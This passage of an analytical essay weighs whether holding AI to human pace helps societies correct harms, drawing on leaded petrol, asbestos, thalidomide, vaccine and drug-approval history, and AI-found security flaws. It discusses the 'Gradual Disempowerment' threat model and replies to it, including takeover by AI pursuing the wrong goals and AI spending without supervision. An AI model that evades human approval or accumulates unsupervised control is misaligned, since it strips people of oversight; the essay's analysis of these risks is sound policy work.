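| Thalidomide, US | 1960–61, from abroad | Never | Approval withheld from 1960 | Action came first |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, US | March–April 2021 | April 2021 | Pause, 13 April 2021 | Weeks |

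Some of these dates are matters of judgement. Counting Britain's 1931 asbestos rules as effective would shorten the gap to 33 years, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

### Leaded petrol

In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that a lead additive used to stop engines from knocking would leave poisonous dust on busy streets. In 1924 five workers died within days at a New Jersey plant that made the additive, and New York State banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the US surgeon general called a conference, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson said that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public recognized the danger.

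According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the manufacturer then stopped selling the additive while a committee of scientists investigated. This was the kind of pause that present-day critics want for AI. The committee spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still cause disease and that the research must continue. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next 40 years the additive's makers conducted and paid for all studies of it.

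The pause failed because it was too short to reveal a poison that builds up over years, and because nobody independent used the decades that followed to investigate. By the time action came, the car industry's interests had changed. In 1970 General Motors, which had once part-owned the additive's manufacturer, announced that it would meet a clean air law by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first reductions in 1973, and the courts upheld them in 1976. By 1980 the amount of lead going into petrol had halved and the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37%. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) notes that dealing with lead in petrol took 60 years, compared with two years to introduce it.

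### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe how little action followed. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study in 1930 found lung disease in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, and in none who had worked with it for less than four. A 1955 study found that long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Yet asbestos imports into what is now the European Union did not peak until the mid-1970s.

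Asbestos disease takes 10 to 40 years to appear, which limits what a slow spread can do:

> People exposed before the harm shows = new people exposed per year × years until symptoms

If 10,000 people a year start working with a material that takes 30 years to make them ill, 300,000 will have been exposed by the time the first group falls ill. Halving the pace would halve that number, which is well worth doing, but the first illnesses would still take 30 years to appear.

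The long delay also let factory owners claim that current conditions were safe, because any evidence of disease came from the dustier conditions of decades earlier. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had improved again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI developers could make a similar argument in good faith, because by the time a study has measured how one model affected schoolchildren or voters, most of them will be using a newer one.

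Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace which estimated that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer asbestos victims if it had banned the material in 1965 instead of 1993. In 1965, most experts already accepted that asbestos caused a rare and deadly cancer. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030.

### Ozone-depleting gases

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead in petrol, also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1977, several years before most of Europe. In 1985 British scientists who had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s reported a large seasonal hole that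 nobody had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first required them to halve production of the main CFCs and later to end it.

Thirteen years is quick for a worldwide agreement, but the gases already released last for decades, so scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around the 2060s. People acted in time to prevent a far worse loss, but they could not repair the existing damage themselves.

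### Thalidomide and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Germans could buy the sedative thalidomide without a prescription from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, a use that nobody had studied. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She had 60 days to respond, but this period restarted each time she found the application incomplete and the company resubmitted it. For over a year she kept asking for more safety data, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

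The delay worked because Kelsey used it to demand evidence and because other countries had not waited. The drug was on sale in more than 20 of them, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, and birth defects there proved that it was harmful. If every country had waited without testing the drug in pregnancy, none would have known more about its dangers when the wait ended. A country that slows its use of AI while others rush ahead could likewise learn from the harms they suffer, but the whole world could not learn this way if it slowed down together.

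The Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine went into use much faster. Government advisers recommended it on 28 February 2021, according to *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. On 13 April CDC and FDA (2021), the US public health agency and drug regulator, announced that they were reviewing six cases of a rare type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses, and recommended a pause. Grens reports in *US Health Authorities Ask for Pause in J&J COVID-19 Vaccination* that they lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

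A slower rollout would have delayed the discovery of this harm. Americans received about 155,000 of these doses a day. At a tenth of that rate, six cases would have taken more than 14 months to appear instead of six weeks. The slower rollout would have spared few people the clots, because six cases would still have had to happen before anyone noticed the pattern. It would only have avoided the doses people received while the first patients were falling ill and their doctors were reporting the cases. If that took two weeks, people would have received about 2.2 million doses in that time, with about two more cases. A slower rollout would also have left far more people without a vaccine during a pandemic.

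Slowing down protects people mainly from harms that take years to appear, however many people are exposed. A rare harm that appears quickly becomes evident once enough people have been exposed.

### What the quicker corrections had in common

The clearest difference between these cases is independent monitoring. The ozone scientists had decades of measurements made independently of CFC makers, and American doctors reported vaccine side effects to a national system. With leaded petrol, the companies controlled the research. An American doctor who studied asbestos workers in the 1960s had to use trade union records, because the manufacturer refused him access to its own.

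An authority also has to be able and willing to stop the harm. Global Health NOW notes that the FDA had limited powers in 1960 but could refuse a new drug on safety grounds, and Kelsey used that power. British factory inspectors had legal powers over asbestos from 1931 but barely used them.

Whether substitutes existed mattered less than one might expect, since all these products had some. In 1925, companies in two dozen countries were already blending alcohol into petrol to stop engines knocking, and some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s. But the makers of the harmful products held these alternatives back. Ethyl, which sold the lead additive, refused to supply fuel dealers who used alcohol in other fuels, and asbestos cartels slowed the spread of other materials.

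The last condition is how much the companies responsible stood to lose. Lead and asbestos companies had large existing sales and the money to defend them, while thalidomide's American distributor was still waiting to launch the drug. The CFC makers resisted too, but the largest of them, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Lead was phased out of petrol after General Motors stopped needing it. Six histories are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they suggest that a harm is easiest to correct before anyone earns much from it, or once the companies responsible can profit from the change.

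### How the best-known collection chose its cases

The accounts of lead and asbestos come from the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume (2001) describes 14 hazards. In case after case, officials ignored credible warnings for years, and the agency concludes that governments should act earlier, on weaker evidence.

The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then well understood. All were "false negatives", things that authorities once thought harmless but that turned out to be harmful. The editors also looked for "false positives", where authorities acted on a warning that proved wrong. They invited suggestions from industry and considered an American publication with some 25 examples, but found none they thought robust. Many chapter contributors had also taken part in the events they wrote about. One contributor on lead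 had directed the research showing that it lowers children's intelligence, and one on asbestos had been a trade union safety adviser.

*Late lessons* can show how correction fails, but not how often, because it collects failures. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings about new products, 30 of them are correct, and authorities act promptly on 20 of those. A collection of the other ten would contain only cases where authorities failed to act promptly, although they had acted promptly on two-thirds of the correct warnings. It would also leave out the 70 warnings that were wrong.

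The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added a chapter on false positives and found them "few and far between". A critic writing for the Cambridge Network objects that the agency's definition excludes most candidates, and calls the report highly political. Both volumes are strongest on mechanisms, and the agency explains well why officials wait. Preventive action imposes clear costs on particular people soon, while the harms of inaction are vaguer, come later and are spread across many people.

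### When each step looks acceptable

Henderson feared leaded petrol because it would do its damage gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI's abilities never leap suddenly and no AI system seeks power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices and army can't ignore them for long. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax, every government could become more like an oil state.

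Each step towards that point could look sensible. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers gets better prices, a ministry that lets AI draft its rules works faster, and those who refuse fall behind. Companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence the governments that might restrain them and the public opinion that might restrain those governments. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would make the change harder to reverse.

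Slower change could make this worse. Suppose voters object only if AI's share of official decisions rises by more than ten percentage points in a year. They would object if it jumped from zero to 60% in one year, but not if it rose by six points a year and reached 60% in ten years. By then, many of the officials who used to make those decisions would have left.

Slow change hides harm only if people compare each year with the one before. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief scientist, in effect did this. He found lead in workers who did not handle the gasoline additive, and later in farmers outside Mexico City, and concluded that such levels were natural and therefore harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that "typical" levels were far from natural. He later studied ancient ice and mummies, and he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried some 600 times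 as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kulveit and colleagues want a similar baseline for AI, with measurements such as AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision.

"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't claim that faster change would be safer. It raises the concern that AI will speed up cultural change until societies have no time to develop resistance to harmful ideas. It also acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

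### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal response, argues that a sudden takeover by AI could leave no time to react, but that a gradual loss of influence would let people understand the problem as it developed and respond better than they could today, perhaps with AI's help. It adds that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

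Leaded petrol is a reason not to rely on slower change to get harms corrected. The harm was gradual and experts understood the danger early, but the response took half a century because the companies that profited also shaped what officials knew. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether people's power to respond to AI would shrink faster than their understanding of it grew. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken the institutions people would use to respond.

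The response also doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax the profits and share them out. It expects power to concentrate in a few hands instead, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that is technically well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered redistribution, and point out that citizens who live on government payments have little leverage over the government that pays them. For the great majority, losing power to a few rich people would be only a little better than losing it to machines.

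*Also very rough response*, a comment defending the paper, adds that the argument would hold even if AI systems did what their developers wanted.

*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual change portray people as too passive. They include the feedback that speeds change up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, political movements and open revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

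People would probably resist, which makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived. Opponents of leaded petrol had the newspapers and a state ban on their side in 1924 and still lost within two years. Resistance seems to matter most when it creates an institution that keeps monitoring the harm after the protests end.

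### Sufficient, necessary or only helpful?

Time alone is not enough for people to correct harms. They had a century to deal with asbestos and half a century to deal with leaded petrol, and in both cases most of the harm came after the first credible warning.

A slow rollout is not always necessary, either. Millions of Americans had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine within six weeks, and officials still acted after six cases of blood clots. They could do this because the clots were serious and unusual, and appeared soon after the injection. Extra time is necessary when a harm is permanent and appears late. Nobody could undo the damage that thalidomide did to a child, so only a delay before sale could have protected families, and only if somebody had used it to look for the danger.

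Time, then, helps people correct most harms, but how much it helps depends on who is watching and whether they can act. Some of the conditions for quick correction are weak for AI. METR can inspect Anthropic only as far as the company allows, no law yet limits how fast a laboratory may use AI to improve AI, and the companies that would lose from a correction are large and growing. A substitute for AI is easier to find, because people who did the work before AI can mostly still do it. If the electricity supplier's AI went wrong tomorrow, its staff could go back to correcting bills by hand. In ten years the supplier may have nobody left who knows how, so a fault it could now fix in a day would leave it dependent on the system that caused it.

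## What does it cost to hold AI to human pace?

Requiring people to approve what AI does delays useful actions as well as harmful ones. Similarly, the wait that kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies would have led to deaths if the drug had been a cure. Requiring approval also weakens defence against attackers, who don't need anyone's approval. The people who approve AI's actions have a heavy workload, and some of the work may move to firms or countries without the limit.

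### Late medicines and early vaccines

New cancer drugs take 6 to 12 years to get from discovery to approval. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* examines 27 trials in which a drug lengthened patients' lives. For each one, it multiplies the gain in survival by the number of people who die of that cancer every year. By this measure, approving a typical drug one year sooner could have saved 79,920 years of life worldwide, or about 219 for each day. The estimate assumes that every dying patient would get the drug. It also counts only drugs that worked, and the trials that show which drugs work take up much of the development time.

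*Unintended Regulatory Caused Early Death* gives a smaller example that is easier to check. In June 2003 doctors heard detailed results showing that bevacizumab helped people with bowel cancer live longer. Europe approved it about 20 months later.

1. About 258,000 Europeans developed bowel cancer each year. If 10% of them met the trial's criteria, 25,800 a year could have benefited.
2. Over 20 months, that makes 43,000 patients.
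3. If each had lived four months longer, they would have gained about 14,300 years of life in total.
4. Spread over roughly 600 days, the delay cost about 24 years of life a day.

The 10% is a guess, and hospitals would not have treated every eligible patient from the first day. But the same calculation can give a rough estimate of the harm from a slower human step. If a reviewer takes a week longer than an AI system to check the application, and nothing else is holding up the drug, patients lose about 170 years of life. They lose nothing if the manufacturer needs that week anyway to build up stocks.

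Bevacizumab also illustrates the drawbacks of haste. The US regulator approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 on early evidence, then revoked that approval in 2011 because later trials had not shown that patients lived longer.

Regulators cause only part of the delay. Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues (2020), in *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs*, found that Europe approved 12 cancer drugs an average of 242 days later than the United States, but patients' access after approval varied widely between European countries. *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* estimates that men in five Latin American countries lost 114,477 years of life because lung cancer drugs were approved late. Some of that delay probably arose because companies applied later in those countries.

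The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law the United States passed after thalidomide had done more harm than good. He found that it greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay against slow ethical review. The law's main new requirement was proof that drugs work, so safety is only part of what it should have improved.

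Covid vaccines show how many lives speed can save. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 39,000 a day. The number of deaths from a one-day delay would have differed from that average, because doses were scarce at first and infections came in waves. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* modelled Rio de Janeiro and found that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster could have prevented some 15,000 deaths there.

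Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within 326 days of scientists sequencing the virus, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*. People still made the decisions, and the US regulator spent three weeks on its first authorisation. Most of the time saved came from testing and manufacturing at the same time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the process to 100 days. A three-week review is 6% of 326 days but 21% of 100. Chen and Stratton's simulation of slow review suggests that the human step already has substantial drawbacks in software.

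### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

The largest benefit anyone has tried to count is an end to most disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch an AI capable of providing it. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to make AI risk an academic subject, so the answer surprised many readers. He considers only people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when:

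> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the AI's medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk, because people can use a delay to make the AI safer. In his later models, he weighs the added safety against the deaths that occur during the delay, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when safety research is very fast, because little waiting is needed, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longer for people who value distant years less or are unwilling to gamble with their lives. Researchers can study the real system once it exists, so he generally favours developing the AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This pause is closer to Amodei's waiting period than to human approval of every experiment.

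We can roughly calculate how much a delay must improve safety to be worthwhile. The calculation assumes, very generously, that the AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, and it counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive.

| Delay | Deaths in the meantime | Fall in the risk of everyone dying that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 0.18 percentage points |
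| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

If Amodei is right that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger, the delay is easily worth it. Bostrom's models are less favourable to waiting, partly because they assume everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean over 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. This overestimate matters less over several decades, as people who are now young grow old.

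Häggström, who thought Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if the launch went wrong. Bostrom acknowledges in the forum version of the paper that a full answer would have to include other important factors. He also grants that if effective treatments for ageing were coming anyway, waiting as long as 50 years might be best. So the case for hurrying weakens if more limited medical AI, with doctors approving what it does, could deliver much of the benefit.

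People who are old or seriously ill lose the most from a delay, while the young and healthy have the most to lose from a disaster.

### Attackers need nobody's approval

WordPress, which runs many websites, released an emergency security fix on Friday 17 July 2026. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. A site owner who approved updates only on weekday mornings would have been exposed until Monday.

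The emergency in October involved PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit found one of the weaknesses, but work on a fix repeatedly stalled |
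| 11 August 2026 | A researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaws |
| 17 October | First known attack attempts |
| 19–20 October | Rumours spread, and a video that Calif published by mistake revealed more |
| 21 October | The software supplier Chainguard released the fix early, and PHP's official release followed |
| November | PHP repaired an incomplete part of the October fix |

The dates come mainly from *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). In 2024 PHP's security team, which decides by consensus, feared that any fix would break other software. Few developers understood the affected code, and nobody knew how to turn the weakness into an attack, but by August 2026 researchers using AI tools knew how.

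The 71 days between the report and the release were useful while the flaws stayed secret, because the largest web hosts could prepare. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) credits this private preparation with helping to avert mass attacks, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. Once attackers knew about the flaws, each day of delay mattered. Attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the fix was incomplete, which suggests that the developers could also have used more time.

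Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, Claude searches widely used software for security flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed the results for the security firm VulnCheck. By early September, Claude had produced 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's later count, which *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November, was 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported, an increase of 15 fixes and about 2,800 reports.

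The ledger probably misses some fixes, since Anthropic's dashboard already listed 421 fixes in September. At that rate, about 84 a month, maintainers would still need nearly five years to deal with 4,866 reports. Some reports will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, which would shorten the queue.

A limit on everyone's use of AI would slow defenders more than attackers. A provider can restrict customers of its service, which might force some attackers to use worse models, but it can't restrict someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Attackers also have little reason to check each action voluntarily, because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, while a company that installs a faulty fix may take down its own website.

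### The people who do the approving

Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step" in reporting the flaws Claude finds. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings on its dashboard and confirmed 94.2% of those. Assuming each check takes two hours, the remaining 31,590 would occupy about 32 specialists for a year. Anthropic has also sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, which shifts the checking to them, since some reports may be wrong. Maintainers already have to correct Claude's severity ratings. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of findings critical or high, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%.

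Many maintainers are volunteers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that a small group of volunteers and contractors reads every report and tries to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has only one full-time employee. Whittaker notes that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that many large companies that rely on PHP pay nothing towards it. In June, VulnCheck was hearing that open-source maintainers and companies' own security teams were overwhelmed. Anthropic now considers how many reports a project already has before sending more, according to its *About this dashboard*.

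Money shortens some of these queues. Anthropic reports that Oracle, which has a large paid staff, is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many fixes as usual.

Reviewing is also tedious. In wartime experiments, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. If approving AI's work is similar, a firm needs more reviewers and more breaks than the hours of review alone would require.

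The cost of human review rules out some useful work. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and an AI action costs two cents. A ten-minute review adds $10, so nobody will use AI for a task worth $5. A two-second approval would add only about three cents.

### Where the work might go

Firms can avoid a limit by moving the work elsewhere, as share traders did when they left the New York Stock Exchange for faster rivals. There is less evidence that AI work would move abroad. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a superintelligence roadmap backed by over $53 billion. The paper places the announcement shortly after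 the statement, but Wu presented the roadmap in September and Alibaba announced the spending in February. The case shows that a Chinese company would probably carry on if others stopped, which is a serious problem for a ban, but not that restrictions had moved any work to China. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

In a 2017 review of research on environmental rules, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that strict rules push some polluting production abroad, but that the effect is small compared with other influences on where firms locate. A firm can move AI work abroad more easily than a steelworks, though a pharmacist still has to hand over medicine where the patient lives.

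A limit can reduce total risk even if some work moves to countries with laxer rules. Suppose 100 actions a day carry one unit of risk each, human approval cuts that to 0.2 units each, and the same action carries 1.5 units in a country with laxer rules. If 30 actions move there, total risk falls from 100 to 59. The limit raises total risk only if at least 62 move. These numbers are invented, and for AI research, where an accident abroad could harm everyone, the risk in the laxer country might be much higher than 1.5.

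### When waiting is cheap

Most of what AI does isn't urgent. If an electricity supplier repays a $10 overcharge a day late, the customer loses about a seventh of a cent in interest at 5% a year.

| Action | Cost of waiting a day for approval |
|---|---|
| Correcting a small billing error | A fraction of a cent |
| Deleting a database or making a large payment | Usually very little |
| Approving a drug that trials have shown to work | About 24 years of life in the bevacizumab example |
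| Installing a published security fix | High, since attacks may begin within hours |
| Blocking an attack in progress | High |
| Launching a far more capable AI | Disputed, and dependent on how much safer the delay makes it |

A rule could therefore exempt urgent actions that people can easily reverse. On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline to protect them from the PHP flaws. An AI agent could do that overnight without waiting for anyone, and a person could restore the site in the morning. Installing new code is harder to exempt, because CrowdStrike's file was also an urgent defence.

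Going faster with AI can also delay its benefits if it leads to an accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors. None ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and most of the 54 had still not restarted ten years after the disaster. The effect of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States is less clear. Regulators approved no new reactors from then until 2012, but utilities had been cancelling orders before the accident because of rising costs and weaker demand.

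Suppose dropping human approval would bring a medical AI system into use a year sooner but carry a 10% chance of an accident that led governments to ban it for 15 years. The average loss would be a year and a half, more than the year gained. Patients would do better to wait unless the chance of such an accident was below about one in 15.
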